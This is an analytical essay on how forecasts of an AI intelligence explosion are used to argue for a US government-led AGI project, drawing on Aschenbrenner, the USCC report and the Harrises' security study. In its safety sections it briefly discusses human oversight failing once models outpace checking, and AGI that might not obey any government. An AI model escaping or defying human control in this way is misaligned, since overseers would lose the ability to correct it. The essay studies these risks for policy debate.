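# How claims of rapid AI progress are used to argue for a government-led AGI project

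## What the proposals ask for and the ideas they rely on

A government AGI project is one in which the state directs the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks. Between June 2024 and April 2025, a former OpenAI researcher, a commission of the US Congress and the founders of the company Gladstone AI published arguments or plans for an American one. The usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. The case relies heavily on the claim that AI will soon do AI research itself, so that years or decades of progress will arrive in a much shorter time. On this view, whoever makes that progress first may be able to dominate everyone else.

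Whether AI progress will be fast is a separate question from whether expecting fast progress justifies putting the state in charge of building AGI. Some people who expect superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks) think a crash program to build it would be a serious mistake.

### The documents and their authors

Four publications carry most of the debate.

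- June 4, 2024: Leopold Aschenbrenner released *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays predicting AGI by about 2027 and some form of government project by 2027 or 2028.
- November 19, 2024: The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), in its *2024 Report to Congress*, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its first recommendation.
- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes that rival powers deter one another from any bid for AI dominance.
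- April 2025: Jeremie and Edouard Harris (2025) published *America's Superintelligence Project*, a partly redacted study of how the United States could set up such a project and keep China from stealing or sabotaging it.

Aschenbrenner's background is relevant to interpreting his essays. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he graduated from Columbia at 19, worked at the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in 2023 joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He says he had shared a brainstorming document on safety and security with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice there, and that the real cause was a memo he wrote warning that foreign actors could steal the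 company's models and methods. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his departure. Theft by China is a main theme of the essays, which came out two months after he was fired.

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund alongside his Situational Awareness essays and gave it the same name. Its backers included the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bet on makers of chips, AI infrastructure and electric power, which are roughly the industries a government AGI project would buy from. Axios noted in its summary of the essay at the time that Aschenbrenner was "not a disinterested party." His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, took a kinder view, telling Goldman that Aschenbrenner was backing his beliefs with his own money.

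Both descriptions seem right. The fund grew to $45 billion, then nearly collapsed in July 2026 and survived with about $10 billion, according to *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026). That November, he still forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028" in his investor letter (Dina, 2026). So there is little reason to doubt that he means it, but his numbers are worth checking against other people's because he stands to gain if investors and governments believe them.

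Goldman describes the intended readers as governments and investors, and compares the essays' ambition to that of the "Long Telegram," in which the diplomat George Kennan set out to alert Washington to the Soviet threat. The USCC wrote for a narrower audience, Congress, which created it in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. It can make recommendations but not issue orders. All 12 members voted to approve the 2024 report, but its 32 recommendations covered subjects ranging from export controls to online shopping, so the vote is weak evidence that each member had examined the case for AGI. One member, Jacob Helberg, clearly had a view. Helberg, an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong (2024) of the news agency Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI."

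Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. Fortune (2025) summarized their message as a warning that treating the AI race like the Manhattan Project could backfire. The Harrises, who founded Gladstone AI, wrote for national security officials and members of Congress. Their work took a year and included more than 100 interviews with specialists, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers.

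These four findings are not independent, so their agreement adds less support than it appears to. The Harrises credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a national project into the mainstream, cite the USCC's recommendation as a sign of growing demand, and thank Hendrycks for particular points. An AI governance expert told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had mostly written up what was already common wisdom inside the leading AI companies. The people in those companies may know best, but the documents still share a common source.

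### The terms

The documents do not all define AGI the same way. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, paraphrases Aschenbrenner's definition as AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level. Such a system could do the whole job of a remote employee. The USCC also starts with human-level ability, describing systems as good as people in every cognitive domain, but adds that they "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task." That is a much higher standard, because a system could do the work of a competent chemist, accountant and programmer without being nearly as good as the best chemist alive.

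The USCC's added clause is closer to what other authors call superintelligence. Hendrycks and his co-authors define that as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks", while the Harrises' definition requires AI to be significantly more capable than people at all tasks. AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players of the board game Go, was superhuman at that one game and useless at everything else. A superintelligence would have that kind of margin over people at almost everything. The distinction matters for policy because people who favor "a Manhattan Project for AI" can have very different machines in mind, and the largest military claims in this literature concern superintelligence.

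An intelligence explosion is the process that would lead quickly from AGI to superintelligence. In the classic version, from 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would design a better one, and so on. Aschenbrenner quotes Good at the start of *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, but his own version only requires AI to become good at AI research, which people already do on computers. For example, a company with 300 human researchers might run a million copies of a system that does their job. If the copies find a training method that makes the next system a better researcher, the company can then run a million copies of that one.

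These arguments constantly use two measures, orders of magnitude and effective compute. An order of magnitude, which Aschenbrenner abbreviates to OOM, is a factor of ten, so two orders are a factor of 100 and five are a factor of 100,000. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, illustrates the scale with a twelve-foot tyrannosaur and a two-foot rooster, which differ by less than one order of magnitude. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better software. If a company buys ten times as many chips and also finds a method that needs only a tenth of the computation, its effective compute rises by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude, one from hardware and one from software.

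With these units one can state the central claim about speed exactly. Aschenbrenner puts the gain from better algorithms at about half an order of magnitude a year. That is a factor of √10, or roughly 3.2. Ten years at that rate give

10 × 0.5 = 5 orders of magnitude, a factor of 100,000,

and he thinks automated researchers could deliver this in a year or less, which means a tenfold rise in pace at the least. The starting rate is not very controversial. The New Atlantis cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that better algorithms halve the computing power needed every eight or nine months. That works out at 0.40 to 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, a little slower than Aschenbrenner's figure. The tenfold jump is the contested part.

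Projections of effective compute also do not establish how much ability will grow. About five orders of magnitude of effective compute separate OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 from its GPT-4 of 2023, a difference Aschenbrenner likens to that between a preschooler and a smart high schooler. It is a further assumption that another five would produce a jump of the same size.

Model weights are the stored numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training can occupy an enormous data center for months, but the result is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. They still need chips to run it, and a great many chips to run a million copies. The Harrises note that an attack that wrecks a data center may stop its owner from using or improving the model for a while, but the model survives if a copy of the weights is safe elsewhere. A country's lead is how much earlier it reaches a given AI capability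 than a rival. A thief who copies the weights can erase a year's lead in the time it takes to move the file, which is why these authors are concerned with spies.

### What a government project could look like

Under ordinary regulation, a company decides whether to build a model, raises the money and owns the weights. The state sets conditions, such as a license, a safety test or a duty to report accidents, and penalizes companies that break them. A government project changes who decides, who pays or who holds the weights, and some versions change all three.

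The most far-reaching proposal is state ownership. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyzes a scenario in which the US government centralizes AGI development under its direct control. The idea has had some support inside the industry. The Harrises recall that a researcher took Jeremie aside during a tour of an AI company and asked him to recommend nationalization. Under state ownership, the government has no outside developer to regulate. It has to oversee its own project through Congress, the courts and inspectors, and any secrecy around the project makes that harder.

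In *IV. The Project*, his chapter on the government's role, Aschenbrenner expects a "more suave" arrangement, similar to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He imagines a joint venture of AI companies, cloud computing providers and the government. In such arrangements, the companies keep their staff and shareholders, while the government specifies what it wants, pays for it and controls who may have it. He notes that Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners freely. As a customer with a large enough budget, the government can also get a dangerous product built, whereas a regulator can forbid such a product but cannot order its creation.

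In the same chapter, the leading companies agree "more-or-less 'voluntarily'" to merge, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site. Competition law normally keeps rivals apart, so a merger under state direction would reverse the usual policy. American companies would no longer have to race each other and could slow down together for safety, but nobody outside the merged company would have the knowledge to check its work.

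The Harrises go into the most practical detail. They propose a public-private partnership in which investors finance the AI and earn a return, and the government pays for security, oversight and research on controlling the system. Most of the specialists they interviewed, including people in government, doubted that the government could run the project from day to day. Cost is the other obstacle, since the largest cloud companies expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of all federal discretionary spending. If one department oversees the project, the Harrises think it will probably have to be the Department of Energy.

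The mildest form is priority funding for private companies. Although the USCC talks of a Manhattan Project, its concrete requests fit this category. It asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority, with money, for AI, cloud and data center companies, and for a "DX rating" for the AI supply chain. A DX rating is the Pentagon's highest priority mark, and suppliers must fill orders that carry it before their other customers' orders. Neither measure would put an official in charge of a company or transfer model weights to the government. Unlike regulation, which attaches conditions to what companies do, these measures would mainly help companies work faster.

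The "Manhattan Project" label has been more popular than any particular plan. By March 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the global AI race the "new Manhattan Project" (Semafor, 2025). The phrase can refer to different arrangements, and evidence for one may not support another. Poor security at AI companies is a good reason to pay for guards and background checks, but it is not enough to show that the government should own the companies.

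Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the state will step in whether or not anyone recommends it. But he also calls the project the only sane option. The New Atlantis reads him as both predicting a government project and calling for one, which seems fair. These are separate claims, because the prediction could come true even if the project is a bad idea.

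### The steps to test

The argument that rapid AI progress justifies state control has four steps, and it works only if all four are true. If someone gives each step an 80 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, that implies about a 41 percent chance that all four are true (0.8⁴).

1. Research speeds up. AI takes over most of the work of AI research, and years or decades of progress arrive in a much shorter time.
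2. The gain spreads to weapons. Better AI quickly becomes better drones, cyberattacks and defenses, even though someone still has to build and test them.
3. A short lead becomes decisive. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could settle a war. Decisive here means enough to defeat or coerce any rival, including one with nuclear weapons.
4. Only the state can manage it. Private companies could not handle the result safely, even under strict regulation and with government help on security.

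## Setting out the argument and finding where speed matters

"The Project", a chapter of Situational Awareness, makes the fullest case for state control. It moves quickly between claims about what will happen and claims about what ought to happen, and takes most of its evidence from earlier chapters. Its premises form two arguments with the same starting point.

### Two arguments

Both arguments assume that:

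1. AGI arrives around 2027, and superintelligence follows within a year or at most a few years.
2. Superintelligence is a decisive military technology, so a country that gets it slightly late may be at its rival's mercy.

The forecast adds two premises about how governments behave:

3. Frightening demonstrations, enormous revenues and perhaps the discovery of Chinese spies in American labs will persuade officials that premises 1 and 2 are true.
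4. A government that believes in a threat this near and this grave takes charge, even if it does so late and badly.

*Forecast:* The United States will have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

The recommendation needs premises about who would do the job best:

5. Private companies cannot be trusted to command superintelligence, protect it from thieves, develop it safely at speed or steady the world afterwards.
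6. The government has a better chance, though perhaps not a good one.
7. Every other option, including regulation, is worse.

*Recommendation:* The government project is the only sane option.

The forecast depends on what officials come to believe, so it could come true even if the facts don't support the recommendation. If officials wrongly became convinced that a few months' lead would decide a war, they would probably still launch the project. A government could also ignore a danger that is real.

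The forecast also covers a very wide range of arrangements. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview released on the same day as the essays, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel got Aschenbrenner to list what would count. His list ran from outright nationalization to something like a defense contract. At the very least, he said, intelligence agencies would have to run the labs' security. Counting more arrangements makes the forecast more likely to come true but less useful for predicting which one to expect.

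The argument's weakest step is the one from military importance to state control. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a July 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, accepts the premises about investment, AGI and military competition. But it notes that armies also depend on electricity, steel, computing and the internet, which governments mostly just buy. Governments can leave these industries open because the secrets lie in the last few steps of production. Knowing how to generate electricity does not enable anyone to build a B-2 bomber. The reply uses Aschenbrenner's own evidence to argue that the same is true of AI. He calls base models "hobbled" until someone adds tools and context, and cites a software benchmark on which GPT-4 solved about 2 percent of tasks alone and 14 to 23 percent with the added software of Devin, a commercial agent. If the military value lies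 in what the user adds, the government can guard the additions and rent the model.

That is a good objection to treating state control as automatic, but it is weaker for a model that can do AI research, because a thief could use such a model to work on its successor without any American military secrets. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) says the scenario that most keeps him up at night is the theft of that model on the eve of an intelligence explosion. How bad the theft would be depends on how fast the stolen model could improve itself. At today's pace, the thief would have gained a good research tool, but at ten times that pace, the thief might catch up with the owner in months. The comparison with electricity is therefore stronger if one expects slower progress.

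### The five reasons for state control

The chapter gives five reasons to think companies cannot manage alone. These mainly support the recommendation, but they also partly support the forecast, because Aschenbrenner expects officials to reason the same way once they see superintelligence as a security matter.

In the chapter, Aschenbrenner describes AGI's military importance as "more like nukes than the internet" and predicts that the whole US arsenal will probably be obsolete by the early 2030s. The armed forces would have to rebuild themselves "within a matter of years". Rapid AI progress makes this rebuilding urgent and turns a short lead into a large military advantage. Aschenbrenner's example is the Gulf War, where he credits the American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 3,000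 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. But a two-year lead would equal 20 years of weapons development only if military research ran ten times faster than it does now. He makes his stronger claim, that a lead of months could be enough, explicitly conditional on "a rapid intelligence explosion".

**Chain of command.** This reason depends least on speed, because it would apply whenever superintelligence arrived. If superintelligence brings military power, a chief executive who controls it has something like a private army, which Situational Awareness compares to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. Aschenbrenner argues that courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American state for more than two centuries, whereas the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first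 time anyone tested them. He presumably means the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. He calls the argument Burkean, after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, meaning that we should trust institutions that have lasted. Speed came up only when Patel objected that the owner of a modern fertilizer factory could have blown up ancient Rome, and that society leaves such people in private business without counting on their benevolence. Aschenbrenner answered that the differences were "speed and offense-defense balance issues", the second meaning that AI might make attack much easier than defense.

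**Security against theft.** The chapter's boldest claim is that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project", though Aschenbrenner qualifies it with "in some sense". His evidence is in an earlier chapter, where he reports a senior security expert's view that China could probably steal an AGI's weights if that were its top priority, even after a crash effort by the company. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the chance below 10 percent. One unnamed expert is weak evidence for a number, but the reasoning behind it is sensible. The state can vet employees intensively, threaten leakers with prison and call on the National Security Agency. In 2024 Google DeepMind, which Aschenbrenner thought was perhaps the best protected lab, rated itself at level 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. According to an indictment that year, a Google employee had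 taken AI code out of the company by pasting it into Apple Notes and saving the notes as PDFs. Speed matters here because, he argues, proper defenses take years to build, while the intelligence explosion may take only a year.

The safety argument depends almost entirely on speed. Companies steer today's models partly by having people rate the answers, which works while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. It stops working when a model writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. Aschenbrenner believes researchers can solve this problem if progress stays gradual. He fears that the move from systems people can check to systems they can't could take less than a year, so that the first serious failure might also be a catastrophe. He therefore says regulation may suit "worlds in which AI develops more slowly", but an intelligence explosion would be "more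 like fighting a war". He imagines officials deciding whether to delay a training run by three months because the safety measurements look ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights. He adds that companies racing one another might not delay at all.

**Stabilizing the international situation.** Someone would have to stay ahead of authoritarian rivals, defend the country against new weapons and stop those weapons from spreading. Situational Awareness takes its models from the nuclear age. One is the Quebec Agreement, under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the bomb and promised not to use it on each other, or on anyone else without mutual consent. Another is Atoms for Peace, the model for sharing civilian benefits with countries that give up their own superintelligence projects. The urgency comes from "compressing a century's worth of technological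 progress into a few years", when "everything will start happening extremely quickly".

### If superintelligence took ten years

To see how much of this argument depends on speed, suppose that the move from AGI to superintelligence takes ten years instead of one. The gain he expects in that one year would take roughly ten at the present pace, without any speedup from automated researchers. Everything else stays the same, including how powerful superintelligence is, China's rivalry with the US, and the skill of China's spies.

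| Reason for state control | What speed adds | With ten years instead of one |
|---|---|---|
| Military importance | A short lead is worth decades of weapons development | **Weakens.** The technology still matters greatly, but the armed forces have time to buy and adapt it in the usual way |
| Chain of command | One company can pull far ahead before anyone reacts | **Survives.** Somebody must still command the finished system |
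| Security against theft | Defenses must be ready before the explosion starts, and one theft can set off a rival explosion | **Survives** as a case for state protection, but **weakens** as a case for state control of development |
| Safety | Officials must make life-or-death decisions within weeks on unclear evidence | **Fails** as a case for a government project, since researchers and regulators have time to work |
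| International stability | Many new weapons appear before anyone has defenses or rules for them | **Weakens.** Diplomats get a decade, though a burst of invention may still follow superintelligence |

Aschenbrenner thinks the security reason would be enough without the other four. The threat would not shrink if AI progressed more slowly, and spies would have longer to work. Harris and Harris believe that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already. If they are right, there is a strong case for government help however fast AI progresses.

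But help from the government is less than a government project. The chapter's security passage calls for "extensive cooperation from the US intelligence community", with invasive vetting, constant monitoring and state protection of data centers. Private defense contractors already live with many such controls. If a private lab under guard counts as The Project, security is indeed sufficient, fast or slow. It does not show that rival labs should merge or that officials should decide when to train the next model. (Nor is the government leakproof. Aschenbrenner's own list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security clearance files from it.)

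His explanation of why the labs neglect security also supports a milder remedy. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for better security falls behind competitors that do not, but the country gains if every lab accepts it. This is a standard reason for a rule that binds every lab. Congress could write and enforce such a rule in ten years, but probably not in one. His explanation therefore supports a government takeover, rather than compulsory standards, only if progress is fast.

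Chain of command survives for a simpler reason. At the end of the ten years someone will control a superintelligence, and it is reasonable to want that person to answer to voters and courts. The slower pace does change how dominant any one company is likely to be. Aschenbrenner warned Patel that a company with a six-month lead could hold the most powerful weapon ever made. At half an order of magnitude a year, a six-month lead in algorithms is worth

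0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.8.

At the slower pace, a company six months behind the leader has methods a little over half as efficient, and it seems unlikely that this advantage would let the leader overthrow the government. At ten times that pace, the same six months would make the leader's methods about 316 times as efficient, a gap of 2.5 orders of magnitude.

If AI progress were slower, the state could also leave development to private companies and reserve the most dangerous uses for itself. Situational Awareness notes in a footnote that private companies help make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess an assembled one. A similar arrangement for AI would address most of the chain-of-command argument without a national project. It assumes that governments would handle such power better than companies, which Patel disputes.

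Patel tried a version of the ten-year test in the interview. He conceded that Aschenbrenner might have a point if AGI became superintelligence within a year, but said that otherwise he firmly favored private development. Aschenbrenner replied that superintelligence would still be followed by years of explosive technological progress. That is a fair answer, so the table lists the international reason as weakening rather than failing. Still, AI systems would improve throughout the ten years and speed up other research, so much of the century's worth of invention would already have arrived by the end of them, at a pace people could follow.

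The strong version of the recommendation depends on a powerful competitor as well as a fast intelligence explosion. When Patel asked Aschenbrenner to imagine a world without a serious Chinese effort, he replied that Russia, Iran and North Korea would still try to steal the technology. But he agreed that if AGI had emerged in 2005, when the United States had no rival of comparable strength, there would have been room for less government involvement.

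### Starting early and running out of options

The speed premise also determines when the project should start. The chapter argues that "if the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better", because officials will need a couple of years to tighten security, learn the subject and build a merged lab. This advice depends on the forecast that the project is coming, so someone who rejects the forecast has no reason to accept the advice on those grounds.

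With a fast explosion the advice is hard to avoid. Say, for illustration, that adequate security takes three years to build. If superintelligence comes one year after AGI, the work has to start at least two years before AGI exists, when many people still doubt that it will. If superintelligence comes ten years after AGI, the government can wait until AGI is in front of it and still finish seven years early. (The first AGI would need protection too, but losing it would be less of a disaster.)

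Patel thought this was a reason to hold back. He called nationalization a "one-way function" and asked why not wait for evidence of whether progress will be fast or slow. This is the best objection in the interview, because waiting has value when a step is irreversible and the facts are uncertain. But the risk of waiting depends on how fast AI progresses, which is the point in dispute. If progress is slow, a year spent gathering evidence uses up one year out of ten, but if it is fast, superintelligence may arrive at the same time as the evidence.

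Aschenbrenner and Patel disagreed less by the end than when they began. Aschenbrenner said he did not expect the government to nationalize anything tomorrow, or before it was clear what was happening. He saw some value in the companies' "responsible scaling policies", under which a developer promises stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous, because they might show when the danger was close. He thought the time to act would be when an automated AI researcher arrived. Patel, too, was willing to reconsider if AI could really replace a top researcher and nothing else stood in the way of superintelligence. They still disagreed about how much to prepare before that point.

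A short timetable also takes away alternatives to the project, and it does so in different ways:

- **Ordinary regulation** is too slow. Aschenbrenner told Patel that safety regulation, as people usually discuss it, means years of bureaucracy and expert consensus, and that he wished there were time for something more deliberate.
- **A pause** hands the lead to China. Aschenbrenner opposes an indefinite halt, but he does want a country with a comfortable lead to be able to spend some of it, for instance by stopping for six months in the middle of the explosion to work on safety.
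- **A treaty** is too easy to break. He contrasts AI with the nuclear arms control of the 1980s, which left each superpower thousands of warheads, so that a cheat could gain little. If a lead of "mere months" were decisive, a country that secretly broke an AI treaty could gain everything.

All three dismissals are weaker on a ten-year timeline. The dismissal of treaties weakens most, because inspectors would have time to catch cheating and other countries would have time to respond. A pause would still be hard to justify, since a rival could use it to catch up, but a year's delay would be a far smaller setback.

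### The Covid comparison

Situational Awareness bases its claim that governments suddenly start taking a problem seriously mainly on the spring of 2020. It says that in late February the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10 percent of GDP. Aschenbrenner expects the same with AI, with a long period of disbelief followed by an enormous response that is "late, crude, blunt."

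The episode does show that a government can go from complacency to almost unlimited spending in a month, which is evidence against the view that a state-led AI program is politically impossible. It is much weaker evidence about who would run the program. Patel pointed out that the only part of the Covid response that worked was Operation Warp Speed, the American vaccine program, and that private companies had led it. Aschenbrenner stressed the government's advance purchase commitments but accepted the model, and said The Project would look more like Warp Speed. This is a large concession, because the vaccine makers did not merge or move to a secret site, and the government's main role was to promise to buy what they made. If this is the most likely form, the forecast is much more modest than the chapter's references to Oppenheimer and Los Alamos suggest.

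Covid was also visible. Hospitals filled up, and officials could count the dead. An intelligence explosion would happen inside company data centers, and for a while the public might notice only that the products were getting better. The chapter predicts that a terrifying demonstration, such as an AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems by itself, will cause similar alarm. That may happen, but it is an extra assumption that the Covid example doesn't support.

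The chapter's other precedent, the Manhattan Project, started slowly. Einstein's letter reached the president in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored its report for months. The full effort began that December, about two years after the letter. If an intelligence explosion lasted one year, a government that took two years to respond would act only after it had ended.

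If the transition is slow, officials may never be alarmed enough to act. Aschenbrenner argues against AI treaties by asking how the climate treaties have gone. The same example counts against his forecast, because governments have acknowledged the threat of climate change for decades without starting a crash program. The sudden government takeover he predicts requires AI to advance fast enough to frighten officials but slowly enough for them to respond. AI progress may well fall in that range, but two cases in which the state eventually acted cannot show that it will.

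### Common misreadings

The most common mistake is to treat a forecast that the government will take over AGI development as evidence that it should. Aschenbrenner separates the two questions in one of his headings, "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". Defenders of the project make the same mistake when they respond to the criticism that it is unwise by saying that it is coming anyway.

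Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement closer to defense contracting than to nationalization, and he told Patel that he had "very mixed feelings" about the whole thing. Dubach therefore oversimplifies his position in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* by saying he calls for "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". Aschenbrenner does make recommendations, though, even if he calls his main claim "descriptive".

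People also misjudge what evidence about speed can settle. Proof that superintelligence will take ten years would not refute the chapter's argument, because the worries about theft and unaccountable executives would remain. If it were proven to be one year away, the problem would be more urgent and the alternatives worse, but the recommendation would still need evidence that a government project would handle the problem better than private companies under strict supervision.

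## What other security reports conclude from fast progress

Aschenbrenner's recommendation depends on a fast intelligence explosion. Other writers on AI and national security sounded just as alarmed in 2024 and 2025, but several of them did not predict one. Useful points of comparison are how fast each writer expects progress to be, on what evidence, what each wants the state to do, and whether that would still make sense if progress were slow.

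Belief in fast progress and support for a state project are only loosely connected. The USCC made the best-known request for a project without arguing that AI would speed up AI research. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect fast progress but reject a Manhattan Project.

### A Manhattan Project without an intelligence explosion

The USCC asked Congress for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. One of the program's two instruments was multiyear contracting authority for the executive branch. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, which is little help to a company deciding whether to start a data center that will take several years to build. Multiyear authority would let the government promise to keep buying. However, Digital Watch noted in *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* that the Commission offered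 no specific funding plans.

The other instrument was the DX rating, which puts an order ahead of ordinary orders and those with the lower DO rating. The Commission wanted the defense secretary to give the DX rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase that could cover a great deal. If a hospital and a DX-rated data center have both ordered a factory's last transformer, the data center gets it. Because the rating does not increase the supply of transformers, other buyers have to wait, and these could include a weapons program with a DO rating.

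The technology chapter of the full report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), never argues that AI will soon speed up AI research, though one would expect to find that argument there. The chapter has long passages on chips, cloud computing, AI models and data, but its closing discussion of what the findings mean for the United States does not mention AGI. It does say that AI and other basic technologies could be a "force multiplier" for innovation generally. Its passage on biotechnology gives the example of Insilico Medicine, a Hong Kong company that claims to have used AI to cut a drug discovery process from several years to 18 months. The claim that AI can speed up other sciences is much weaker than the claim that AI will keep improving itself in a loop.

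The chapter's evidence about China does not suggest a desperately close race either. The Commission cites an estimate that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips. Industry insiders put Chinese generative AI at least a year behind, and the chairman of Alibaba said two, although by June 2024 some analysts thought the best Chinese models had matched GPT-4 on certain measures. (Critics later complained that the Commission had shown no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI.)

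The Commission's remaining argument is that whoever leads in key technologies, especially those with "first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power. This may well be true of AGI, but it has to be shown. Being first brings a lasting advantage in some industries and very little in others, and the Commission does not explain in the chapter how long a lead in AGI would need to be or what it would achieve.

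The chapter also gives mixed evidence on how well states do this kind of work. Researchers whom the Commission cites found that most of China's government investment funds fell short of their ambitions, partly because of unrealistic goals and bureaucratic constraints. But China's electric car and battery industry dominates the world market after receiving at least $230.9 billion of state support between 2009 and 2023. Batteries existed before the subsidies, though, and scaling up a known product differs from inventing one that nobody knows how to build.

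The Commission's program is hard to plan because its definition of AGI mixes human-level ability with superiority to the best human minds. A program to "acquire" AGI could stop at the first or continue to the second. This ambiguity hardly matters if the two are a year apart, as Aschenbrenner expects, but if they are ten years apart, the choice between them determines most of the program's length and cost. The Commission therefore needed a view about the speed of progress to specify what it was proposing.

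Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, defended it in a February 2025 interview with Axios, alongside the vice chair, Randall Schriver. Kuiken said that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. Asked how the project would work, he said it would have to use contracts with AI companies, as the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had, and that the Commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch." Contractors did much of the work on both projects, but the Army ran the Manhattan Project and told its contractors what to build, and the Commission did not ask for that power.

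Kuiken's main reason for urgency was that China might surprise everyone. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume this could happen at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for warning. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks earlier, which gave his point some force. Schriver worried less about light regulation than about being "asleep at the switch" while China pulled ahead. Kuiken's argument rests on not knowing what a rival can do, so it would apply at any pace of progress. It is also very hard to rebut, because any evidence that China is behind may be out of date. The argument can justify better intelligence on Chinese AI, but it doesn't justify a race without further support.

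Axios also asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Kuiken replied that there were risks along the way, but that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government. Most Americans would presumably agree, but his answer doesn't address the risk that AGI might not follow either government's orders.

Sixteen months after the recommendation, a Commission analyst described a contest that the recommendation fits poorly. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) repeats the 2024 definition of AGI word for word but argues that China is pursuing something else. Chinese policy documents use the term "general AI" for broadly capable systems that companies adapt to particular industries. China's labs mostly publish their model weights and charge low prices, so that more people use the models and improve them. Factories and robots that run on the models then produce data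 that rivals cannot easily get, which makes the next models better. These are also feedback loops, but their pace depends on how fast factories operate.

Luong's figures show how different the two strategies are. In 2025 the largest American training run she lists, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ used for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, yet she finds the performance gap narrow. She takes this partly as a sign that making models bigger brings diminishing returns. The improvements she credits instead, such as better architectures and better training after the first stage, are gains in algorithms, which automated researchers would be working on, so her finding does not imply that AI progress is slowing. A more awkward point for the 2024 recommendation is that, if leadership comes from having AI in every factory, a crash program to acquire a single capability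 may succeed at something China is not competing for.

### Timelines from inside the companies

Harris and Harris make the argument that the Commission left out. They say the labs plan to set off an intelligence explosion much as Aschenbrenner describes, by using more computing power and machine-generated training data to build AI agents that can do AI research. The Harrises think this plan needs no major conceptual breakthrough, because it relies on scaling trends that have held for more than 15 orders of magnitude.

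The Harrises' evidence on timing comes mostly from conversations. Insiders told them that in February 2025 AI was already writing up to half of their lab's code, and that they expected the share to reach 75 percent by the end of the year. Many people in Silicon Valley believed they were less than a year from AI that could do most software engineering. The Harrises call this belief "well-founded and genuine." Their interviews are good evidence that it was genuine, but it is harder to learn from interviews whether it was well-founded, particularly when the people interviewed work for companies that raise money on such forecasts. Writing code is also only one part of doing research.

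The two brothers write that there is "no guarantee" of superintelligence soon. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Securing Superintelligence*, a podcast interview about their work, Jeremie Harris argued that any AI better than people at everything, including AI research, must almost by definition be the product of an intelligence explosion. But he said the explosion could take anywhere from weeks to years, because hardware is hard to build and physical processes take time.

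In *America's Superintelligence Project*, the Harrises argue neither for nor against launching a project, despite the title. Perrigo makes this point in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article for TIME, but finds the report's tone hawkish. The Harrises have no doubt that the purpose of a project would be to gain a substantial lead over China and keep it. They press most firmly for protecting AI labs and data centers, with or without a project.

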